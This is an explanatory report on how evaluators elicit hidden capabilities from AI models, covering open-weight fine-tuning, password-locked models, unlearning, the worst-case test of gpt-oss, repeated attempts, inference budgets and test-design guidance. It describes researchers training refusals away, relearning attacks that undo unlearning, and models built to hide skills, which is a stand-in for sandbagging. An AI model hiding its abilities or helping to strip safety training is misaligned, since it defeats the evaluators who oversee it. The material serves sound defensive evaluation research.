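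When a developer publishes the weights, anyone who downloads them can fine-tune them in private. Tse and colleagues write that the developer then cannot observe how people use the model or trace misuse to its source. The developer also cannot withdraw the weights, and a fix reaches only users who choose to install it. The main remaining barrier is the substantial computing power and expertise needed to fine-tune the largest models. But only one person has to do it, because that person can share the modified copy with everyone else. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that malicious users can train a published model for harmful tasks as well as undo its safety training.

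The set of reachable configurations, R, is therefore much larger when the developer publishes the weights, because it then contains every fine-tune that anyone could afford. If the weights are private and nobody steals them, R contains only the fine-tunes that the developer makes or sells.

### Teaching a skill or bringing it out

A model that lacks a skill can get the same test score as one that has the skill but doesn't show it. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) explain in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that someone with few resources may be able to bring out an existing skill through fine-tuning, whereas teaching a new one takes much more information.

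They measure that information with a quantity called excess description length (EDL). During training, they record the model's loss on each new example just before the model learns from it. The loss, in bits, is 0 if the model was certain of the right answer and 1 if it gave that answer a 50% chance. With n training examples:

EDL = (sum of the n recorded losses) − n × (the final model's average loss on new examples)

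In a hypothetical example, two models start with a loss of 4 bits and end with a loss of 0.5 after training on 100 examples. The first model's loss drops to 0.5 after a single example, so its EDL is 53.5 − 50, or 3.5 bits. The second model's loss falls steadily over all 100 examples and averages 2.25, so its EDL is 225 − 50, or 175 bits. Both models have the same loss before and after training, but the second needed 50 times as much information.

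One example can be enough because it can show which of the model's existing skills the task calls for. If a model is equally likely to apply any of eight skills, an example that identifies the right one provides three bits of information about how to answer every later question.

*Bits That Count* applies this measure to several families of models and reports that bringing out a skill takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching it to a comparable level. Controlled experiments support this interpretation. Donoway and colleagues report that a task needed 10 to 100 times less information when they had first taught the model a relevant skill. EDL fell to nearly zero when they shuffled the answers so that there was nothing to learn.

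*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* tests fine-tuning that can change only a small part of the model. Training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights recovered up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. So few weights cannot store much new knowledge, which suggests most of the skill was already in the model.

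Donoway and colleagues warn, though, that a model can improve quickly at first even when the skill is new to it, because it may only be learning the expected answer format. Their measure also depends on the training procedure, and so far it covers only supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example answers.

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) argues that the type of training doesn't determine whether fine-tuning brings out an existing skill or creates a new one. Supervised examples can come from a stronger model and contain methods the weaker one would never have found, while reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, may only make a rare success common. The paper's test is whether the original model could already produce the behaviour within a realistic budget, for example when given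 many attempts. Whether a skill counts as new therefore depends on the budget. For an evaluator, the distinction mostly helps estimate the resources needed for fine-tuning, since missed capability includes anything that feasible fine-tuning adds, whether or not the skill was there before.

### Password-locked models

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built their own models with hidden skills because few natural examples are known. They trained models, mostly with about 7 billion weights, to perform well when the input contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. They then fine-tuned these models without the password to see how much of the hidden performance came back.

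On tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, one good worked solution was often enough to recover most of the locked performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, probably because each answer carries so little information. Fine-tuning on one category of problems usually restored performance on the other locked categories too, even when each had its own password. Like the small number of examples needed, this suggests that the training brought out an existing skill rather than teaching a new one. However, examples from a subject that the researchers had never locked were not very effective.

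The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. When a weaker model wrote the worked solutions, the locked model outperformed that model but often stayed far below its own performance with the password, however many solutions it received. Greenblatt and colleagues remark that this weakens an evaluation of Claude 3 in which Anthropic fine-tuned the model on examples from an earlier Claude. The problem becomes serious when a model is better at a task than anyone who could write examples for it.

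In that case an evaluator might still be able to recognise a good answer and reward it. Reinforcement learning of this kind recovered most of the locked model's hidden programming skill. It did worse on mathematics, because the locked model imitated a weak model so bad at the subject that there were hardly any correct answers to reward.

These locks are artificial and may be easier to open than natural ones. In a small experiment, models that had the lock from the start of training took two to four times as many examples to unlock as models that acquired it later, though still only a small number. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) cites a finding that fine-tuning on harmless, unrelated data can erase most of the behaviours that researchers plant in test models.

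The same paper describes later attempts to strengthen the lock and improve the unlocking. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) combined password locking with circuit breaking, the safeguard that disrupts a model's internal processing. On programming tasks, the combination held up against prompting but not against fine-tuning. For cases where good examples are missing, Mallen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned locked models on examples from a weaker model, then used that weaker model to score the answers during reinforcement learning. This recovered almost all of the hidden performance.

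An evaluator who has tried only prompts has weak grounds for saying that a model lacks a skill. Fine-tuning on good examples is a much stronger check. But Greenblatt and colleagues caution that their method tests for skills some prompt could have revealed, and gives little evidence of what new tools or longer training would add.

### Skills that developers tried to remove

A developer may try to leave no hidden skills in a finished model by using unlearning, which is further training meant to remove a skill or a body of knowledge. The effect often does not last. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes a study in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous abilities that one method had suppressed. So few unrelated examples could hardly have retaught those abilities, and the study concluded that such methods mainly obscure knowledge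 and leave it in place.

Newer methods seem to do better. *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection* (2025) reports that most methods it tested pushed accuracy on the unwanted material below 40%, close to the 35% expected from guessing. Accuracy then rose above 45% after one pass through similar training data and to about 50% after five. The paper's own method kept it below 40%. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) likewise found that an older method failed almost completely under a demanding attack, while its own weakened far less than the next best. In both cases the inventors tested their own defence, and other people may find attacks that they did not try.

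The other way is to leave the relevant data out of the original training. *Deep Ignorance* found this fairly durable for text, but the evidence from biology is less encouraging. Evo 2 is a published model trained on genetic sequences instead of text. Its developers left viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms out of its training data so that the model would be of little use for designing dangerous viruses.

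Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, fine-tuned Evo 2 on the kind of data excluded from its training and recovered part of the missing performance. On one task relevant to misuse, involving a virus the model had never seen, its score rose from 0.5, which is chance level, to 0.59, compared with 0.8 for a tool built for the task. The fine-tuned model also became better at predicting other unseen viral sequences, but its advantage over a control model fine-tuned on viruses that infect bacteria was not statistically significant.

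*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) found that fine-tuning quickly restored performance on viruses closely related to those in the new training data, but restored it weakly or not at all on more distant ones. On a different task, the correlation between Evo 2's predictions and laboratory measurements rose from 0.034 to 0.164, close to the result for a model whose developers had excluded no training data. The fine-tuning took about 29 hours on one high-end processor.

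Part of that knowledge may have been in Evo 2 before fine-tuning. Without fine-tuning, the researchers could extract predictions from the model's internal activity that were about as good, with a correlation of 0.159. Leaving out the data had lowered the model's score on the standard test more than it had lowered the quality of the predictions researchers could extract. Wei and colleagues stress that all these correlations are modest and that the model is not easy to exploit for harm.

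### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it investigated whether an attacker could fine-tune the larger model to reach the company's High threshold in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. It also investigated whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology (*gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, 2025).

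In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack by a skilled team that had at least a million dollars to spend on computing and could collect specialist data, but could not build a model of this quality from scratch. Using OpenAI's own reinforcement learning software, they first trained a nearly final version of the larger model to stop refusing. Its refusal rate on unsafe requests fell to almost zero, with no loss of general ability. They then trained it further in each of the two fields.

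For biology, the researchers used public and internal question sets and trained the model to work with a web browser. Scores rose substantially on many tests. On one set of long-form questions, the released model scored zero because it always refused, while the fine-tuned model scored above the human experts' baseline. The fine-tuned model was still worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even though the researchers had made training data to address that weakness.

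The fine-tuned model beat o3, which OpenAI had rated below High, by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and trailed it on the others. In outside tests run with SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528, a rival open model, with browsing. The similarity to o3 offers limited reassurance, because ChatGPT agent had also been roughly level with o3 on most of SecureBio's tasks, and OpenAI still rated it High.

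For the cybersecurity training, the researchers gave the model 264 hacking challenges, a terminal and a browser, and blocked sites that published solutions. Its score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In simulated networks, where an attack takes a long sequence of steps, every model scored zero unless it received hints.

Wallace and colleagues attribute the contrast to what the training changed. Most of the gain in biology came from ending refusals and adding the browser. In the hacking tests, the original model had never refused, and browsing produced useful information in only 4% of cases. The model failed mostly for general reasons, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up on a promising approach. Supervised fine-tuning and a scaffold that chose among several possible next steps added no more than four points.

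According to the study, OpenAI had also cut several sources of biological text by about half in gpt-oss's original training. The model still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without that cut. Halving the text on a subject evidently reduces a model's ability in it much less than the near-complete filtering in *Deep Ignorance* does.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High in either field, and the company released it. The test supports that conclusion for an attacker with roughly the data, methods and budget that the researchers used. It is far better evidence than a refusal rate, which describes the model only before attackers change it. But the test cannot establish how much capability an attacker could add, because the training sets were small and included no real, previously unknown software flaws, the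 scaffolds were simple, and the researchers did not try putting back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out. Anyone with a copy of the weights can still try what the researchers did not, with tools that did not exist in August 2025.

The comparison with other open models has the opposite bias. Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss to estimate its worst case but did not fine-tune the other models, which makes gpt-oss look like a bigger advance than it was. On most biology tests, another open model already scored at or near the level of the unmodified gpt-oss, so the finding that releasing gpt-oss added little is better supported than the finding that no attacker could bring it to High.

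### Whether attackers could get the capability elsewhere

People who can fine-tune a large model well may not need the one being evaluated. *Gradient Immunity* (2026), which proposes a defence against malicious fine-tuning, leaves the best-resourced attackers out of its threat model partly because they could train or adapt a different model. If so, a developer that tests for every possible fine-tune is spending money on attackers it cannot stop.

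The objection is strong when equally good or better alternatives exist. That was largely the case for gpt-oss, and other public models outperform even a fine-tuned Evo 2 on some of the tasks that matter for misuse. The objection does not apply to the first model to reach a new level of capability, because no alternative exists yet.

It also assumes that fine-tuning takes rare skill, which is becoming less true. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, by Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, describes how Lukosiute, an AI engineer with no experience in biology, tried to repeat the experiment by Black and colleagues with Claude Code over a weekend in March 2026. The original had taken an expert several weeks. Her attempt cost about $760, and the agent never refused. The fine-tuned model improved clearly on the data it had trained on, but its improvement on unseen viruses was again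 not statistically significant.

One person did this fine-tuning, with professional experience of AI and training code that the earlier team did not have, so it does not show that a complete novice could do the same. The work still shows that fine-tuning a model takes much less skill than building one. Plenty of people could soon have enough skill to fine-tune a model but not to build one, and a published model may be their only way to get the capability. People with no skill at all can download the fine-tuned model if somebody shares it.

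Developers can also apply the objection too often. If each developer compares its new model only with models others have already published, every release can look like a small step while open models as a group move towards a dangerous level. Wallace and colleagues raise this problem and advise developers to consider the absolute risk of a release as well as the risk it adds.

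## Components used together and repeated attempts

Someone who fine-tunes a model can also give it a browser, a better scaffold and as many attempts as they can pay for. An evaluator who tests these one at a time learns how much capability each adds to the tested configuration, but the same component may add much more, or less, when another is present.

### Two components at once

Suppose an agent writes programs, and one available tool runs a program against a set of tests and reports whether it passed. These invented figures give the share of tasks the agent solves.

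| | One attempt | Ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 10% | 13% |
| With the tool | 12% | 35% |

The tool alone adds 2 points and the extra attempts alone add 3, so an evaluator who adds up the separate gains would predict 15% for both. The interaction is the difference between the real score and that prediction:

interaction = 35 − 12 − 13 + 10 = 20 points

Together the two components add 25 points, 20 of which appear only when both are present. An agent with ten attempts but no tool produces ten programs and has little basis for choosing the one that works. If it has the tool but only one attempt, it can detect that its program fails but cannot write another.

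*Coupling Planning with Episodic Memory in LLM Agents for Software Issue Resolution* (2026) reports a real experiment of this form. A coding agent attempted the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified with a planning component, with a memory, with both and with neither, three times each. The gains from adding each component alone summed to 2.9 points, while adding both gained 5.0 points. The 2.1-point interaction between them is statistically significant (p = 0.011), though far smaller than the one in the invented example.

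Components can also interfere with each other. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five components on Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, using questions that require facts from several articles. Over ten repeats, the agent averaged 0.233 out of 1 with tool use alone and 0.177 with all five components. A larger model might handle the extra text from the components better.

As with scaffolds, interactions between components are hard to measure when scores are close to the maximum. In *RPMS* (2026), retrieved rules raised Llama-3.1-8B's success rate on simulated household tasks by 14.9 points, and rules plus a memory raised it by 23.9. The pair raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate by only 11.9 points, but this brought it to 98.5%, leaving little room for a larger gain.

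The number of configurations needed to measure every interaction at least doubles with each added component. *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (2026) covers three tools with eight configurations, but ten components would need 1,024, even with only one version of each.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If a system has a chance p of solving a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

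1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 18% in ten attempts and 87% in 100.

Somebody still has to find a right answer among the hundred. On average only two are right, so picking one at random succeeds 2% of the time, the same as making a single attempt. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer but also 5% of the wrong ones. It will accept about seven of the hundred, two of them right. The first answer it accepts is then right only 29% of the time, and further attempts don't improve that figure. A good set of tests for a program is a much better checker, but it may not be clear whether a written laboratory protocol works until somebody tries it.

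The formula also applies to each task separately, because p differs between tasks. An agent that averages 2% on a benchmark might have a 2% chance of solving every task. It might instead solve one task in fifty every time and never solve the rest, in which case a hundred attempts at each task would still solve only 2% of the benchmark.

Real results often look more like the second case. In *VERITAS* (2026), a system built on Claude Haiku 5.5 tried to prove the same 69 theorems in three separate runs. It proved 34 in all three runs, 4 in two, 4 in one and 27 in none. The average success rate was 55%, so the formula predicts that the three runs together would prove about 63 theorems, but they proved 42.

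Attempts can also affect each other. A real network may lock an account or alert its owner after a failure, which makes the next attempt harder. But an agent that reads the record of its last failure may do better the next time.

### What $36 of computing can add

*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) estimates how far an attacker could improve a hacking agent on a fixed budget of eight hours on one high-end processor, which would cost less than $36 to rent. The attacker could make more attempts, allow more steps in each, have the model rewrite its prompt after a failure, have it redesign its own scaffold, or fine-tune the model on its own successes. The attacker could not get help from an outside expert or a stronger model.

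The test ran a 32-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5 on 36 InterCode exercises, which come from a competition for high-school students. The original agent scored 0.58 on a single attempt. With the budget, the score rose by more than 40% in relative terms, to above about 0.81. Rewriting the prompt after each failure worked best, and it beat the same number of plain repeats with only one more call to the model each time.

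Part of the 40% comes from repeated attempts, since the comparison is between many attempts and one. This is fair for these exercises because the agent can tell when it has found the flag and can start again after a failure. An attacker who gets only one chance has to put resources into preparation instead, and Wei and colleagues found that fine-tuning and scaffold redesign use a lot of compute relative to the capability they add.

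The experiment mostly measured the five methods separately, so it doesn't show what all of them would achieve together. One result suggests that the gains would not simply add up. Fine-tuning on 33 successful runs, with five passes through the data, improved the agent on new exercises. Ten passes raised its single-attempt score on the practice exercises further, but lowered its score over many attempts, because its answers had become less varied. The best version of the model therefore depends on how many attempts the attacker expects to have.

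### Five of six Olympiad problems

In July 2025, a pipeline that combined repeated attempts with checking produced a much larger gain. In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Huang and Yang (2025) tested Google's already released Gemini 2.5 Pro on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. The model wrote a proof, checked it for errors under a separate prompt, revised it and checked again. The pipeline accepted a proof after it passed five checks and abandoned a run after ten failed checks in a row. It solved five of the six problems.

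MathArena, a project that tests models on new competitions, had given the same model 31.6% of the marks on the same problems. That was the highest score of any released model MathArena tested, according to Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO*, and the score came from choosing the best of 32 candidate answers.

The comparison has weaknesses. In the first versions of the paper, the prompts for two problems contained hints, one to use induction and the other to use analytic geometry. Huang and Yang later solved both without hints, using more compute. As *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (Dang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) points out, the budgets were also very unequal, since the pipeline can use thousands of model calls on one problem.

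MathArena then ran the published code on a university competition held after the code's release. The pipeline scored 94.5%, compared with 57.7% for the model alone. This is better evidence than the Olympiad result, because an outside group did the testing and the problems were new.

Luong, Hwang and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) found a much smaller effect in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*. They ran the same pipeline up to 100 times per problem and had human experts grade the proofs.

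| Problems | Gemini 2.5 Pro alone | With the pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| 30 basic problems | 55.2% | 69.5% |
| 6 from the 2025 US olympiad | 33.3% | 52.4% |
| 6 reworked from the 2024 IMO | 7.1% | 19.1% |
| 18 new problems at IMO level | 15.9% | 17.5% |

On the new problems, the whole apparatus gained two marks out of 126.

The failure seems to have come from the checker. The pipeline accepted a proof for 28 of the 30 harder problems, and most of those proofs were wrong. Dang and colleagues argue that a model that keeps revising a proof to satisfy a checker can end up with a wrong proof that passes the check, especially when the same model writes and checks the proof. Their own pipeline picks out the claims a doubtful proof depends on, then asks copies of the model that have not seen the proof to prove each claim and its opposite.

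With the same Gemini 2.5 Pro, this method more than doubled the earlier pipeline's score at less than a tenth of the cost. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 23.8% in a single call and 85.7% with the method, according to an automatic grader whose marks agree closely with human ones. An evaluator who had tried only the earlier pipeline would have concluded that checking and revising add little on hard problems.

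A checker can also discard drafts that could have led to a proof. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) tested a first check that used less compute and passed only the most promising drafts on for revision. In 44% of the problems examined, it would have discarded the draft that later became an accepted proof. In the same paper, later rounds of revision helped less. Of 51 problems with no accepted proof after the first round, the second round produced proofs for 18, the third for 11 more, and the last four rounds combined for only 4.

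### Scores at larger inference budgets

Longer runs give an agent more room to revise, so a score also depends on when the evaluator stops the clock. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with the security company Irregular, found that success on hacking tasks rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens:

score ≈ a + b × log₂(tokens)

Each doubling of the budget thus adds about b points but costs twice as much as the previous doubling. About 8% of the tasks needed between 10 million and 50 million tokens. Models from before November 2025 gained less from the larger budgets than newer models did. A run with the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, so the expense comes mainly from running many tasks several times.

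The score cannot follow this formula forever, since it would pass 100%. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) looked for the point where scores level off in other fields. They gave six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 far more tokens than published tests normally allow. They counted a curve as level if a tenfold increase in tokens would add less than one point.

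| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget | Average gain (points) | Still rising at the end? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | some models |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | mainly newer models |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | all six |
| SWE-bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | some models |
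| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | none |

The FrontierMath figure is based on only twelve problems. On AISI's hacking tasks, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens. The small gains in programming don't mean the budget is unimportant there, because the usual budgets for those tests are already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability* starts from 1 million tokens instead of the usual limit and reports a gain of about 25% on the same two programming tests when the budget is raised to 10 million.

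These curves partly depend on someone being able to recognise a right answer. McFadyen and colleagues let the models submit many answers in one run and counted the run as a success if any of them was correct. When they counted only the first or the last answer, scores fell on most of the tests. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25.2 points when the model received feedback on whether each answer was right, and 9.3 when it did not. The smaller gain is closer to what a user with a new academic question could get, because that user has no answer key. A programmer with a good set of tests is closer to the case with feedback.

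A small token budget makes an evaluation miss an agent's ability on the longest tasks first, because tasks that take a skilled person longer also take an agent more tokens. One of AISI's simulated networks would take an expert about 20 hours to complete, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI also estimates the length of hacking task that the best models complete 80% of the time. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased that estimate from about 2 hours to 14. AISI notes elsewhere that the longest task in the set takes 12 hours, so the 14-hour figure is an extrapolation.

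An evaluator with a fixed budget also has to choose between one long run and several short ones. McFadyen and colleagues compared one run with ten runs of a tenth the length, counting the ten as a success if any of them solved the task. The short runs scored 18.9 points higher on Humanity's Last Exam but only 2.8 points higher on FrontierMath, where GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did better with one long run. Newer models generally gained less from splitting the budget.

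*Infrathon* (2026) made a similar comparison on six tasks in which agents speed up the software that AI systems run on. One long run beat the best of two or four shorter ones in nine of twelve comparisons. GPT-6 Astra did better with the long run on all six tasks, while Claude Opus 5.5 did better with short runs on three of them.

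## Choosing which components to test

Evaluators can test only a handful of the reachable configurations, and which ones they should pick depends on the claim the result has to support. Kirgis and colleagues give the example of a token limit that stops a hacking agent early. The limit makes the score wrong if the test is meant to measure the agent's general ability to attack networks, but if the test is meant to measure one particular model, scaffold and budget, the score is right and the only doubt is whether it applies to real use.

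### Four choices

| What the evaluators test | Question the score answers | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|
| The product as shipped | How will the system that customers receive perform? | Approving a product |
| One standard scaffold for all models | Which model does better under these conditions? | Comparing models |
| The strongest configuration the evaluators can build | What is the most that this team could get out of the model? | Showing that a capability exists |
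| Whatever a specified actor could build with a stated budget | Could this actor obtain the capability? | Claiming that a model cannot do something |

Testing the product as shipped makes sense for approval because users will encounter exactly those tools, limits and filters. The result no longer applies once the product changes. It is also a poor guide to misuse if customers can access the model through an API, since they can then replace the product's software with their own.

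Zhang and colleagues accept two ways to compare models as valid. The first is to run every model in the same standard scaffold, so that conditions are equal, but they warn that the ranking holds only for that scaffold. The second is to run every model in several scaffolds and report how much the scores vary and how often the ranking changes. They argue that people read a published agent score as a fact about the model, as a sign of the field's progress, or as a fact about the model and scaffold together, and that only the last reading is well defined.

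Testing every model in the same scaffold can be unfair to some of them. Kirgis and colleagues list cases in which a company's training made its model do worse in open-source scaffolds. Zhang and colleagues cite xAI's Grok 4, which scored 58.6% on SWE-bench Verified in an open-source scaffold and 72% to 75% in xAI's own. Averaging over many benchmarks doesn't solve this problem, because each has its own scaffold and the errors may not cancel out.

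The strongest configuration is the natural choice for testing whether a capability exists at all, since one genuine success is enough to show that it does, as *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) also argues.

A claim that a model cannot do something needs to specify the actor using it. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from CSIS, a Washington policy institute, describes dangerous-capability tests as measuring what a model can enable "a particular actor" to accomplish. Once evaluators have named the actor, they can say which configurations are beyond that actor's reach. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* distinguishes malicious actors by their elicitation skill, knowledge of the field and available computing power. Wallace and colleagues followed this approach with gpt-oss when they assumed a skilled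 team with at least a million dollars to spend.

This approach depends on an accurate description of the attacker. If the real attacker has a bigger budget than described, the result does not cover them. Evaluators also imitate the attacker only once or twice, while a popular model may face thousands of people who each try something different.

Starting with the strongest configuration often saves work, even when the claim concerns a weaker actor. If that configuration clearly fails, an amateur with fewer resources will probably fail too, so there is little point in building the amateur's version. If it succeeds, the evaluators have to find out whether the weaker actor could have assembled it. This shortcut doesn't work when the actor is more skilled than the evaluators, as a government hacking unit might be.

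### A procedure, with an invented example

Suppose a developer sells access to a coding assistant, keeps the weights private, and wants to tell a regulator that customers cannot use the system to break into company networks.

The developer must first state its claim in a form that a test could refute. "Cannot help with hacking" is too vague, so the developer claims that a customer with ordinary programming skill, three months and $5,000 cannot get the system to solve 30 of 60 specified hacking tasks. Real reports are seldom this specific. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked developers' reports on models including Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4 and o3, and found none that specified concretely what would have falsified its conclusions.

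The next step is to identify the actors and their access. A comment on the 2024 post *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* proposes separating hazards that remain behind enforceable protections, such as a secure API, from those that would exist if someone stole the weights. The hypothetical developer doesn't sell fine-tuning and limits its claim to customers, so theft would need a separate claim and test.

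The developer then lists every component, including those that are off, empty or weak, and notes who can change each one. Next it runs a small test of whether each component has any effect. The test uses 40 practice tasks, with three attempts at each, and measures the average number solved, which is 8 for the shipped product.

At a minimum, the developer switches each component on, but for some components this reveals nothing. Switching on an empty memory, for example, leaves the score at 8. So the developer also strengthens each component, for example by filling the memory with notes written by a security expert, and then tests it alongside the components that have already helped. With web search and a better scaffold, the system solves 19 tasks, and the last column of results shows the effect of adding a third component to that pair.

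| Component and its state in the product | Who can change it | Added alone (8 without it) | Added to search and better scaffold (19 without it) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search, off | Any customer | 13 | – | Include |
| Scaffold, simple | Customers using the API | 12 | – | Include |
| Memory, empty | Any customer | 9 | 25 | Include |
| Document store, empty | Any customer | 9 | 19 | Exclude |
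| Email connector, off | Any customer | 8 | 18 | Exclude |
| Fine-tuning, not offered | Developer only | not tested | not tested | Exclude |

The memory shows why the last step is needed. On its own, it added one task, which could easily be luck. With the other two components, it added six, because in this hypothetical example the expert's notes described long methods that the simple scaffold always cut short.

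This screening used ten configurations: the shipped product, five components added alone, the pair, and three additions to the pair. Testing every combination of the five components would have taken 32. At 120 runs per configuration and $10 a run, about the average cost of AISI's long hacking runs, the screening costs $12,000 instead of $38,400. However, it would miss a document store and an email connector that were useful only together.

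When a screening result is unclear, it is usually better to include the component, because leaving out one that matters can make the conclusion false, while testing one that does nothing wastes some money. The exception is a component that lowers the score, because an attacker would switch it off.

The developer runs the chosen configuration on the 60 tasks, none of which it used for practice. The shipped product solves 12. With search, the better scaffold and the filled memory, the system solves 33, so the claim is false. Its success rate is 55%, down from 62.5% on the practice tasks. Some drop was to be expected, because the developer picked this configuration for its practice score.

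The developer also records what it left out and why:

- Document store: web search already finds the same manuals. The reason fails if customers can load material that is not on the web.
- Email connector: no task involves email. The result therefore does not cover phishing.
- Fine-tuning: customers have no access to it. The reason fails on the day the developer starts selling it.

*Declare and Justify* (2024) argues that regulation based on evaluations can work only if evaluators make their assumptions explicit. A list of excluded components does this for the choice of what to test. A reader who disagrees with one exclusion can then ask for one more test run instead of rejecting the whole evaluation.

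### Published guidance on elicitation

METR's (2024) example elicitation guidelines cover in detail what to do when an agent fails. The aim is to estimate the capability someone could plausibly reach with a moderate amount of further work, without evaluators having to do all of that work themselves. Under the guidelines, evaluators should give the model the best available scaffold and tools, including at least a command line, room for written reasoning and some way to manage tasks that are too long for the context window. If they have several scaffolds or fine-tuned versions, they should use whichever scores highest.

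Evaluators then sort the failures into three kinds. METR calls a failure "spurious" when it has an easy fix and is unrelated to ability, such as a bug that cuts off the task instructions. Evaluators should fix these even during the final test, or count the run as a success. A "real" failure has no obvious fix. Evaluators should try to remove it on practice tasks, but if it occurs in the final test, they should count it in the score. A "tradeoff" is a failure whose fix would cause problems elsewhere. An agent that checks every step may run out of tokens, but telling it to hurry would hurt it on tasks that need care. Evaluators can treat a tradeoff as either spurious or real. They keep working on the practice tasks until they have dealt with every major kind of failure, or with the five most important.

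A missing component can cause either a spurious failure or a real one. A missing software package causes a spurious failure, so METR's evaluators would install it. But METR counts a failure as real when the ideal tool would take a lot of labour to find or build. That failure stays in the score, although somebody with more time might build the tool later. To cover this gap, the evaluators state at the end that they know of no easy way to improve performance dramatically, and that their safety margin is sufficient. Ideally, another team then tries to beat their score.

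When METR published the guidelines, it had not carried out a full evaluation by this method, and it called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". This caveat matters because other bodies refer readers to METR. For example, the July 2026 best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government institutes and other bodies that test AI, leaves scaffold design and the configuration of test environments to other guidance, including METR's example protocol for testing agents. That protocol, which METR also released in March 2024, recommends the elicitation guidelines for any evaluation that depends on a model's capabilities.

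AISI's protocol is a checklist for its own research teams. Like METR, AISI recommends giving models suitable tools, building good scaffolds and repairing glaring failures. It puts more emphasis than METR on experimental design, asking researchers to set a proper baseline, run a pilot study and guard against leaked answers. Researchers also report attempts that did not work, which later evaluators need to know whether a component was found useless or never tried. AISI treats the more intuitive parts of the craft as norms that are still changing.

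The Frontier Model Forum's guidance is looser. It notes that developers' methods differ with their resources, how capable they expect the model to be, and how they plan to release it. It lists both "proper elicitation" and "consistent testing protocols across models" among the things that make findings valid. These two can conflict, so a developer could cite the Forum to support either using one scaffold for all models, for consistency, or using the best scaffold for each, for proper elicitation.

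AI companies' safety frameworks depend on which components evaluators choose to test. *Declare and Justify* describes Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework as plans that use evaluations to estimate whether current models have dangerous capabilities and to predict whether future models will. Evaluators can base these predictions only on models they already have, so leaving a component out of a test distorts both the estimate and the prediction.

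There is wide agreement that evaluators should make a real effort at elicitation, but much less on how much effort to make, on whose behalf, or with which components. None of the developers' reports that *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* examined gave full details of its elicitation. Zhang and colleagues ask more narrowly that anyone who publishes an agent's score describe the scaffold, including how it builds the input, handles tool calls and checks the output. This would take very little effort and would let readers see when scores are not comparable, though it would not make them comparable.

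### Components that were present but unusable

A component can be listed and switched on but play no part in the test, and the pass rate won't reveal this. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, by an AISI team, points out that a pass rate alone also doesn't show whether more engineering would help, or how much each extra unit of effort would gain. Finding out any of these things requires reading the logs.

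Kirgis and colleagues divide a log into what the agent received, what it did and how the grader judged it. An evaluator can check a component, such as a tool, by going through these in order. The inputs show whether the scaffold's instructions mentioned the tool and gave the right format for calling it. The inputs can be hard to reconstruct because the benchmark, the scaffold and the model's provider may each add instructions, which sometimes contradict each other. The record of the run shows how often the agent called the tool and what the tool returned.

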